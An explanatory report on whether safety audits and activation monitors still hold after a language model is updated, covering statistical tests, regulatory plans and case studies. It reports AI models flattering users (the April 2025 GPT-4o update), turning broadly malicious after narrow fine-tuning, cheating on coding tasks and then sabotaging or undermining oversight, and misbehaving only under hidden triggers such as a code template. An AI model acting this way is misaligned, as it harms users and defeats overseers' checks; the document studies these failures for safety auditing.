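Correct answers are also harder to establish. A tissue sample can often show which disease a patient has, but two good doctors may write different summaries of the same notes. For questions without one right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. The MHRA participants noted that conventional regression testing, which checks that familiar inputs still produce the expected outputs, is poorly suited to such systems.

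A successor might also do well on a test because its training data included the questions and answers, and a tester cannot easily rule this out. In a briefing on generative AI, FDA observes that developers typically cannot know everything in the very large datasets used to train these models.

With these difficulties in mind, the workshop participants thought a PCCP could probably cover refinements to a language model's instructions if performance stayed within set bounds. They thought switching to a different version of the underlying model would fall outside a PCCP in most cases. A customer who wants to carry safety findings over to a new release is usually asking about that kind of switch.

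According to Arnold & Porter, FDA asks in a discussion paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could make up for less complete tests when errors are frequent and minor and the company can correct them. It would work poorly for rare disasters, because a disaster may be the first evidence of a problem.

### One property at a time

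The best reply to these objections is that a plan need not cover the whole model. FDA's discussion paper suggests evaluating the finished medical product as patients or doctors use it, rather than the foundation model alone. An auditor could write a plan for one use of a language model, or for one property. The plan would then have a defined purpose, and experts could agree on correct answers for a limited set of cases.

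The reply is convincing for properties that experts can grade and whose failures are common enough to measure. It is less convincing for a finding that a model cannot help someone build a weapon. Few people are qualified to grade the model's answers about weapons, and a general improvement in its scientific ability could overturn the finding.

Dividing a model into properties also has drawbacks. Suppose a release must pass 40 separate plans, and each test wrongly fails an acceptable version 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, an acceptable release has an 87 per cent chance of failing at least one test. To reduce that chance, the developer would have to run larger tests or accept wider margins. The 40 plans also don't cover any property for which nobody has written a plan.

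### An illustrative plan for a language assistant

The plan below is an illustration with invented numbers. The audited property is that the assistant fails to recommend emergency care for less than 2 per cent of user messages describing symptoms that need it. Clinicians wrote 2,000 such messages, and the audited version failed on 20, or 1 per cent.

- The allowed changes are further fine-tuning of the audited weights and rewording of the assistant's standing instructions. A newly pretrained model, a new tool or a change to the safety filters requires a new audit.
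- The divergence limit applies to a large random sample of ordinary health conversations. Software sorts each reply by whether it recommends emergency care, a doctor's appointment, self-care or nothing. The average total variation distance between the versions' probabilities for these four kinds of advice must be at most 0.02.
- The direct test uses the clinicians' 2,000 messages. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the successor's failure rate must lie wholly below 2 per cent. The interval for any increase over the audited version must lie wholly below 0.5 percentage points.
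- The stopping rule ends reliance on the old audit if the successor misses either limit. The developer then keeps the audited version in service or commissions a new audit. It may not adjust the successor and try again on the same messages.

The divergence limit cannot protect the audited property by itself. If emergencies make up 5 per cent of health conversations, a distance of 0.02 would allow the failure rate in emergencies to rise by 40 percentage points. The limit is meant to catch side effects that the direct test would miss. Fine-tuning might, for instance, make the assistant send people with minor complaints to hospital, which Innolitics reports that FDA's paper also treats as a harm. Under the plan, the share of all health conversations that end in a recommendation of emergency care can rise by at most 2 percentage points, and nobody has to decide which recommendations were right.

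The assistant can answer the same message in different ways, so the developer should collect several replies to each message. The developer should also compare the audited version's replies with one another to see how much they differ by chance.

Low divergence also helps with the direct test. Suppose the successor handles 3 of the 20 failed messages correctly but fails on 6 new ones, for a total of 23 failures. The failure rate has risen by 0.15 percentage points, and the interval for the increase extends to about 0.44, so the successor passes. Another successor might correct 12 of the old failures and add 15 new ones. It also fails on 23 messages, but its interval extends to about 0.66, so it does not pass. Because this successor differs from the audited version on more messages, chance has more influence on the result, and the developer would need a larger test to rule out a serious decline.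 Closeness to the audited version doesn't prove that a successor is acceptable, but it reduces the amount of testing needed to show that it is.

The plan should assign some of the checking to someone other than the developer. An outside auditor could keep the 2,000 messages secret, run the test and decide whether a failed test should be repeated. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering a similar role for independent organisations, which might maintain test sets or carry out parts of an assessment.

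A company that builds a product on someone else's model could use the same plan, but only if it knows when the model has changed. FDA has raised the idea of a voluntary, confidential file on each foundation model. Innolitics reports that the file could include the developer's commitments to give notice of updates. But the agency notes that developers have little incentive to disclose such information.

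The plan also needs a rule for problems that appear after release. The MHRA participants thought that a PCCP should state when a company must return to an earlier version, and that a change the company cannot adequately monitor should not qualify for a plan. In this case, clinicians could read a random sample of 1,000 health conversations each week. About 50 would involve emergencies, so at a failure rate of 1 per cent the clinicians would find one failure every two weeks on average. They would soon notice if the assistant stopped recommending emergency care altogether, but it could take them months to detect a doubling of the failure rate.

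## Testing whether a successor stays within the limit

A limit on divergence is useful only if someone can check whether a successor is within it. Most tests for language models detect change, raising an alarm when they find enough evidence that two versions differ. Carrying safety findings over to a successor requires evidence that the two versions are close, which takes more data. For rare failures, gathering this evidence takes at least as much data as testing the successor directly.

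### Estimating divergence from samples

A customer or regulator who uses a model through an interface sees its replies but usually not their probabilities. Counting how often each reply appears does not reveal the total variation distance between two versions, because long replies almost never repeat. If a tester draws 1,000 long replies from each of two identical versions, the two sets may have no reply in common. The distance calculated from the counts would then be 1, although the true distance is 0.

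Testers therefore replace each reply with something simpler, such as a toxicity score or the kind of advice it gives, but chance can still inflate the measured distance between versions. Suppose a version answers a certain message by recommending a doctor's appointment half the time and self-care the other half. In two sets of 10 replies from this same version, the share recommending an appointment will differ by 0.18 on average. Averaging over more messages doesn't remove this error, because distances are never negative, so the errors can't cancel. This is why the illustrative plan for a language assistant called for several replies to each message and a comparison of the audited version with itself.

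### Behavioural shift auditing

The test by Richter and colleagues looks for evidence that the distance between the two versions exceeds a tolerance ε, without estimating the distance itself. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the two versions are within ε of each other.

1. The tester sends the same prompt to both versions, and a scoring program gives each reply a score from 0 to 1.
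2. A small neural network converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. The tester has trained it on earlier prompts to give higher numbers to the audited version's scores than to the successor's.
3. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each prompt, the tester multiplies the stake by 1 plus the audited version's number minus the successor's, and divides it by e^*ε*.
4. If the stake reaches 20, the tester concludes that the versions are more than ε apart. Otherwise the tester retrains the network on all the scores so far and sends another prompt.

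With a tolerance of zero, numbers of 0.2 and −0.1 multiply the stake by 1.3, and 12 such results in a row bring it to 23. If the versions are within ε, the multiplier before the division averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^*ε*, so the stake cannot grow on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, there is then at most a 1 in 20 chance that the stake ever reaches 20. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate above 5 per cent.

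The distance in this test is the largest gap that any permitted network could produce between its average outputs on the two versions' scores. It never exceeds the total variation distance between the scores, but it can be much smaller if no permitted network picks out the scores that changed. A low value therefore doesn't give the same protection as a low total variation distance. The test also pools scores over all prompts, so the pooled scores might not change if a successor became more toxic about one group of people and less toxic about another.

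Richter and colleagues first tried a tolerance of zero on three open models, a Llama, a Gemma and a Mistral, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned away each model's safety training, saved 10 altered versions of each, and scored replies for toxicity. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. False alarms stayed below 5 per cent when they compared each original with itself.

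A tolerance of zero is too strict for most updates, so the researchers also looked for sensible positive values. They fine-tuned Llama on five sets of tasks, such as translation or turning code into text, and average toxicity rose. One of the five models became more toxic than a Llama model deliberately trained to refuse less. The researchers set the strictest of these tolerances at 0.0038, the distance produced by changing Llama's sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five models every time with 4,000 prompts, but at 0.076, the distance to the less-refusing model, it flagged almost none.

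Choosing ε this way shows how large a change is compared with a familiar one, but not whether the change is safe. In a second trial, the tolerance was set to the size of the effect of adding worked examples to translation prompts. The test correctly flagged Aya-23-8B, a multilingual language model, in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. But Aya was much better than Llama at translating, so a developer who wanted better translations would have had no reason to reject it.

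### Checking for an identical model

A regulator who has certified one version may only want to know whether the company is still serving it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for this. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from a reference copy and from the company's interface, then compares pairs of replies position by position, counting matching tokens or characters. If pairs from the same source match more often than pairs from different sources, by more than chance would explain, the tester concludes that the models differ.

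With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave different replies from the weights Meta had published. No test cost more than a dollar. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

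This test is an easy way to check that the model in use is still the one that was audited. It is much less useful for a successor, which is already known to be different. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, and the test could usually detect the change on Wikipedia text after a single pass through the data. Almost any real update would therefore fail the test if the tester collected enough replies. The estimated distance between the models is more informative than the pass or fail result, but it explained only 39 per cent of the variation in coding accuracy differences.

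### Reversing the burden of proof

When a test finds no significant change, the versions may be close or the test may have been too small to detect a difference. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which one version succeeds and the other fails. Suppose a successor's failure rate has doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, and it still fails wherever the audited version did. On 100 prompts, the tester can expect one new failure, but the exact form of McNemar's test needs at least five to show a significant decline. The chance of missing the increase is therefore more than 99 per cent. If developers could treat such a result as a pass, they would have a reason to keep tests small.

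Very large tests have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, points out that with its more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter would be statistically significant.

An equivalence test assumes that the versions differ by at least a stated margin unless the data show otherwise. The standard method uses two tests, one to rule out a decline as large as the margin and the other to rule out an improvement as large. Usually only the first, called a non-inferiority test, matters for safety. The Fibresolve plan used this test, and *Suitability Filter* (2025) applies the same idea to classifiers on new data. Testing on few prompts makes it harder for the developer to show that the successor is within the margin. In the example above, one new failure in 100 prompts is consistent with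 an increase of up to 4.7 percentage points, so the successor would fail any test with a smaller margin.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for how many test questions this takes:

*n* ≈ 6.18 × *d* / *m*²

Here *d* is the share of questions that exactly one version answers correctly, and *m* is the margin. If the two versions are equally accurate, a test of this size has an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a decline as large as the margin. By the usual calculation, its chance of showing equivalence in both directions is only about 60 per cent, not the 80 per cent Singh gives for the formula, and reaching 80 would take nearly 40 per cent more questions.

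Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between original and compressed models. The median disagreement was 12 per cent of questions. At that rate, a test with a margin of 2 percentage points requires 1,855 questions, and halving the margin quadruples that number. The number of questions needed is proportional to the disagreement, so versions that agree more often can be tested with fewer. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the two versions typically disagreed on 4.8 per cent, and a tester needs about 750 questions. On the easier MMLU, they typically disagreed on 14 per cent, and the tester needs about 2,160.

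Average scores hide most of this disagreement. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Singh also examined 16 public claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a margin set in advance or the question-by-question results needed to check the claim.

Evaluators can instead report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. This gives readers more information than a pass or a fail and lets them apply their own standard, but a release rule still needs a margin set in advance.

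Reversing the behavioural shift test to show that two versions are close would be harder than reversing a comparison of accuracy. A tester can show that the versions differ by finding only one network that separates their scores, but showing that they are close requires establishing that no permitted network could do so. This is manageable when each reply has been reduced to one of a few categories, but difficult for the full text of long replies, because almost every reply is unique.

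### When direct testing is cheaper

A tester can also check for a rare failure by running the successor many times and counting its failures. If it fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, so a tester who sees no failures in 3/*p* trials can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*. Showing that the rate is below a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

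If the successor fails once, the tester needs about 4.7/*p* trials instead of 3/*p* to support the same claim, and if it fails twice, about 6.3/*p*. A successor whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3/*p* trials without a failure. To pass reliably with that many trials, its failure rate has to be far below the limit.

Measuring the total variation distance between the two versions' outputs also takes many runs, because the whole change might be one kind of reply that appears once in 100,000 replies. Counting failures takes about as many runs and measures the failure rate directly.

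Measuring divergence between the two versions can take less work than grading every reply when replies are harder to grade than to generate. Suppose an expert needs 10 minutes to judge a reply. Grading 3,000 replies takes 500 hours. If software finds that the two versions gave materially different answers to only 60 prompts, the expert can judge both versions' answers to those in 20 hours. This saving depends on the software, because the expert never sees a dangerous change that the software misses. The saving also disappears when running the model uses most of the resources, as in tasks that take an agent many hours.

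Measuring divergence may also save work when an audit covers many common behaviours, since one set of paired replies can show which have changed and need a full test. Richter and colleagues recommend their method for this kind of screening. Screening can direct testers to a problem, but they still need an equivalence test for each finding they want to carry over to the new version.

### Reusing old transcripts

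An auditor who has kept the audited version's transcripts and their scores may be able to estimate the successor's average score without generating new transcripts. The auditor multiplies each old score by the transcript's probability under the successor divided by its probability under the audited version, then averages the results. Reinforcement learning researchers reuse old runs in the same way.

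Suppose an auditor has 1,000 transcripts of the audited version answering the same request. It refused in 900, gave vague advice in 90 and dangerous instructions in 10, a failure rate of 1 per cent. The successor gives these three replies with probabilities of 88, 9 and 3 per cent. Each dangerous transcript gets a weight of 3 because the successor is three times as likely to produce it, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 3 / 1,000, or 3 per cent. With only three possible replies, the auditor could read this rate directly from the probabilities, but the calculation also works when every transcript is different.

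The example can be extended with a fourth reply, also dangerous, that the audited version gives once in 100,000 times and the successor gives once in 50, with correspondingly fewer refusals. The successor's true failure rate is then 5 per cent. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 transcripts contains the fourth reply, in which case the estimate stays at about 3 per cent. If the reply appears once, its weight of 2,000 adds 200 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is right on average over many audits, but almost every audit would miss the new danger, and the few that caught it would give a failure rate above 100 per cent.

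Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, accurate reweighting needs about e^KL samples, where KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the old one in nats. A divergence of 2 nats requires about 7 transcripts, and 10 nats requires about 22,000. Kishino and colleagues typically found 7 to 34 nats per passage between neighbouring saved states of one model, which would require between 1,100 and nearly 600 trillion transcripts.

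*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) explains that, for a rare event, the relevant divergence is between the new distribution restricted to that event and the whole of the old distribution. For the fourth reply in the example, this divergence is ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, so the auditor needs about 100,000 transcripts, which is roughly how many it takes for the audited version to produce the reply once. This number stays the same however common the reply has become in the successor.

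Long replies make the weights vary widely, as long runs do in reinforcement learning. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that the variance of a whole reply's weight grows exponentially with the number of tokens. Partly for this reason, *OTROPE* (2026) proposes evaluating models from old records without using probability ratios.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested whether they could rank several systems by reweighting the replies of another, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Even after they smoothed the extreme weights, reweighting put only 47 per cent of pairs of systems in the right order, no better than guessing. When they instead generated fresh replies and scored them with an automatic grader adjusted to match a more expensive one, they got 94 per cent right. They blame poor coverage for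 the failure of reweighting, because only 19 to 49 per cent of the old system's replies fell in the region where 90 per cent of a new system's replies would lie. They think reweighting may still work for short outputs or near-identical systems.

Fresh replies are cheap, so an auditor can usually generate them and save money by grading them automatically. But the auditor then carries the automatic grader over from one version to another as well. Landesberg and Narayan checked their grader against a small sample of more expensive grades for each system. It remained accurate for three of the four other systems but was badly wrong about one designed to be unhelpful.

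### Limiting changes to one property

Some audit methods let a company change its model freely as long as one audited property stays the same. Researchers have developed these methods for classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The property is usually statistical parity, which compares how often two groups, such as men and women, receive a yes.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that changes its model after an audit but must still give the same answers to the auditor's questions. Randomly chosen questions may not constrain the company enough. Suppose a group has 200 members, the auditor asks about 100 of them, and the company can choose any combination of answers. The company can later change its answers for the other 100, moving the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof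 if every model that agrees with the recorded answers has nearly the same parity gap. They describe how to choose questions that achieve this when the auditor knows what type of model the company uses.

Such an audit may need enough questions to reconstruct the model, which makes it difficult to carry findings over to a successor. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that a company that must keep all those answers has essentially the same model as before and cannot make a useful update. This is a little too strong, because Yan and Zhang require the remaining models to agree only on the parity gap, and quite different models can have the same gap. But if a type of model is flexible enough to give any combination of answers, as in the example, the auditor has to fix the answers for nearly everyone.

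Ajarra and Basu instead have the company declare the models it might switch to, called the strategic class. The auditor does not need to know what type of model the company uses now. From a sample of the current model's decisions, the auditor looks for the prospect class, which is the set of models in the strategic class whose parity gap is within a tolerance of the current model's. A strategic class is weakly auditable if a finite sample is enough to find one such model with high probability, and strongly auditable if the auditor can find all of them and exclude the rest.

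Every finite strategic class is auditable in both senses. Weak auditing requires a sample of the order of (18/ε²) ln(8*N*/δ), where *N* is the number of permitted models, ε the tolerance and δ the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 models, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 86,000 decisions. By a similar bound, about 3,000 decisions are enough to measure the parity gap of one chosen successor. The larger sample covers all 1,000 candidates at once, which is worthwhile only if the company might use many of them.

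For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu define a new measure of flexibility, the SP dimension. It counts the different ways a class can treat the two groups, leaving out differences between models that do not affect parity. A class is weakly auditable exactly when this number is finite. For example, straight-line classifiers can label three suitable points in all eight possible ways, but only five of those differ in how they treat the groups. Auditing parity can therefore take less information than learning the whole model. However, a class with unlimited capacity to fit arbitrary labels is not even weakly auditable. Finding every acceptable model in an infinite class is generally intractable, so Ajarra and Basu sample models from the class to estimate what share is acceptable.

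Tests of the method used records of criminal defendants and school students. The original model was a simple logistic regression, and the permitted replacements were small neural networks or random forests, which combine many decision trees. With 1,000 labelled decisions, the method estimated the share of acceptable replacements to within half a percentage point. Its estimates of the parity gap were less accurate. The error was below the tolerance of 0.005 according to the paper's text, but 0.023 for the defendants and 0.008 for the students according to its summary of results. An error of that size is unsurprising, since chance alone can easily shift a gap measured on 1,000 people by 0.03.

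Ajarra and Basu suggest applying the framework to language models but leave this to future work. Under the formula for finite classes, the sample in the earlier example would rise to about 640 trillion decisions if the permitted updates were all possible settings of 8 billion weights stored at 16 bits each. A developer could reduce the sample by declaring a short list of finished candidates, but the auditor would then be testing each candidate directly for the property, before release instead of after it.

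### Monitoring tools on a new version

Developers also want to carry over their monitors to the next model. Many monitors that read a model's internal activity are linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to flag things like harmful requests. Researchers usually measure a probe's performance by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

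Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in 12 ways and applied the old probes unchanged. After the weights were compressed, the AUC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3 per cent of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell by that much in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, and about one probe in seven became unusable by Duan's standard. Probes for private information degraded most, with large drops in 57 per cent of cases across all updates. The figure was 8 per cent for probes that distinguished requests a model should refuse from harmless requests that resemble them.

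The AUC can understate the damage because a working monitor must keep false alarms low. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median AUC fell by only 0.024. But at a threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, the median share of harmful requests caught fell by 10 percentage points.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal rather than erased it. Duan also found a way to repair the old probes without new labels. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions, fits a mathematical map from the new version's activity to the old version's, and applies the old probe to the mapped activity. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, although Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or if its AUC rose above 0.70.

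Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports better results without any repair. The experiment used four base models and two successors of each, one a chat model and the other a reasoning model fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers. The direction in the models' activity that separated safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. The size of the turn did not predict the change in accuracy, so measuring it cannot replace testing the probe. Tsatsos used prompts from XSTest, as did Duan's most stable probes, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

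Tsatsos calls the result similar observed accuracy, "not demonstrated equivalence", because the experiment could not rule out a moderate loss. The threshold also carried over less well than the ranking. At the default setting, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent on the reasoning models.

These probes were all applied to successors built from the same weights. A successor pretrained from scratch may have a different number of internal values, so the old probe may not work on it directly. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get round this by comparing the model's internal activity on each input with its activity on several hundred fixed reference examples, and using the similarities to describe the input. The developer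 runs the reference examples through the new model once and can then apply the old probe. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85 per cent of their accuracy above chance. On one safety dataset, however, AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.86 even with the most promising source model, and some transfers failed even though a probe trained on the new model worked well.

A developer therefore has to retest a monitor on each new version, and the 3/*p* rule applies to the monitor's misses. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor catches at least 95 per cent of a successor's cheating, a tester needs about 60 known cases, and the monitor must catch them all. The tester also has to find those cases without using the monitor, which rules out collections like METR's 14 confirmed cases from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

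## Small updates with large effects

A measured limit on total variation distance also limits how far a successor's failure rate can rise on the tested inputs. But people who want to reuse an audit often have only weaker evidence, such as that the update was small, average behaviour hardly changed or the successor passed the usual tests. A successor can be much less safe than the audited model even when all three are true.

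### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what went wrong.

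OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model. This time the changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal to reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

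The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the test scores and user reactions, and released the model.

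By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, and the restoration took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

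OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update. It has not published how far the weights moved, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weight change was small. The change in behaviour was clearly not small, and the main fault was in what the tests measured. Comparing the old and new models' replies to ordinary messages would probably have revealed a difference, but the sycophancy would have been mixed in with intended changes of tone. A sycophancy test on the finished model would have identified the problem. User ratings were a poor substitute because a flattered user may well give a thumbs-up.

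This model would also have passed under a PCCP that didn't measure sycophancy. But FDA's requirement to assess the combined effect of several changes addresses the weakness in OpenAI's reasoning from separate tests.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

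Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o showed misalignment on 44 test questions after training on the incorrect answers, but not after training on the correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, one version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced emergent misalignment in a reasoning model.

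Wang and colleagues traced the effect to patterns in the model's internal activity. One pattern was strongest when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that rewarding bad answers on one subject strengthens a character who also behaves badly on others. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person might behave elsewhere.

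The size of the effect is hard to predict. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 27 to 35 per cent of trials after narrow training on medicine, finance or sport. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a test of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the rate only from 0.07 to 0.68 per cent.

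Limiting the size of the weight change would not solve this. Many developers fine-tune by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, whose complexity is limited by a number called the rank. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), raising the rank from 1 to 64 lowered the share of coherent prose answers that were misaligned from 15.8 to 3.1 per cent. The simplest update caused the most misalignment outside the subject it was trained on, while higher ranks produced more insecure code, the behaviour in the training data. The pattern appeared in a model with 32 billion weights but not in smaller ones.

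Testing the finished successor reveals this form of misalignment if the questions go beyond the subject of the update, but an overall score may still hide it. In Kaplan's preliminary run, fine-tuning on harmful advice left the average score across seven kinds of behavior unchanged, although scores for two of them, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, clearly shifted.

Developers do not usually train models on thousands of deliberately bad answers, so these experiments exaggerate the risk from a normal update. Learning to cheat during reinforcement learning is a more realistic case. Kaplan describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks and then became misaligned on six evaluations, including one for sabotage. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in a model that cheated, which scored zero on the main misalignment test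 but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

Small updates can also repair a model. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to about 0.1 per cent by training on roughly 120 examples of secure code. However, a model that does well on a standard test after such an update may still be misaligned.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

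In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen if a few bad examples slipped into a large training set. GPT-4o trained on these mixes gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data. When the researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a Python code template, the rate was 22.3 per cent for a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code and 25 per cent for one trained on 90 per cent.

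In another experiment, they trained the model on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and never when a user said they were bored on a road trip.

Training a misaligned model on good examples only partly repaired it. After GPT-4o had trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time when the prompt used the coding template, about ten times the rate without the template. In a related experiment, training on the model's own replies, which reduces forgetting, helped only partly. When the prompt repeated an instruction from training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own replies and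 21.6 per cent after training on another model's replies.

Premise 4 fails in these cases because the test questions lack a feature that some real inputs have. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 contains such a feature and the successor responds badly to a quarter of those messages, giving an overall failure rate of 1 in 4,000. A tester who draws 3,000 messages at random has a 47 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and the average divergence will be tiny. But if the feature is a coding template, a customer whose software puts every request into that template would get bad responses to about a quarter of its requests.

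A developer can look for these failures by writing test prompts that resemble the new training data. An outside auditor can do this only if the developer discloses what that data contained. Measuring a model's internal activity may also help. When 5 per cent of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues saw increased activity in the pattern linked to dubious characters, although the models' misalignment scores were still zero.

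A model's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason step by step before answering, on medical advice with a varying share of harmful answers. With reasoning switched on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded 75 per cent, but the same weights with reasoning switched off became steadily more misaligned as that share grew. An audit with reasoning on therefore does not support a claim about the same model with reasoning off, which matters because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

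### Harmless training data

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that even harmless data can weaken safety training. According to *SafeTune* (2026), a leading model complied with more harmful requests after they fine-tuned it on a standard collection of instructions with no harmful examples.

Other researchers have since found the effect in many open models. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports it in two older models after training on mathematics problems, sentiment labels or code. *SafeGene* (2026) covers five model families, four ordinary tasks and three safety benchmarks. On average, the share of successful attacks rose from 32.2 per cent before fine-tuning to 39.9 per cent afterwards. This increase of 7.7 percentage points would exceed most non-inferiority margins, but it is far from a total loss of safety training.

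The damage also varies with the data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that fine-tuning on ordinary safe instructions largely preserved the tested models' refusals, but that another set of examples with harmless content substantially weakened them. They conclude that the risk depends on which behaviour the training changes, not only on whether the data are harmful. A plan that permits any fine-tuning on harmless data would therefore be too broad unless it also required a safety test of each resulting model.

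According to one proposed explanation listed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. If so, changing how a reply begins can turn a refusal into compliance. Suppose the audited version refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and the successor refuses 60 per cent, with no other difference. The KL divergence of the successor from the audited version is about 1.2 nats on those requests. If harmful requests make up 1 in 10,000 inputs, the average over all inputs is only 0.00012 nats.

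A small average divergence is misleading here because so few of the inputs are harmful requests. To address this, a developer can easily rerun the refusal tests on the finished successor, but a single result may not be reliable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety scores varied surprisingly when they made seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure. Test results for one fine-tuned version therefore may not hold for another made with nearly the same procedure. *SafeTune* also notes that released versions from a single model family can score unevenly across safety benchmarks, so one benchmark is not enough.

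### The limit on tests before an update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that black-box tests, which examine only a model's replies, cannot certify that a model will stay safe through later updates. Two models can give identical answers to every question an auditor could ask, yet after the same single training step one stays safe and the other gives forbidden replies. This is possible because different weights can produce the same replies, and the effect of a training step depends on the weights. Under mild technical conditions, the result holds for any set of forbidden replies and any update data.

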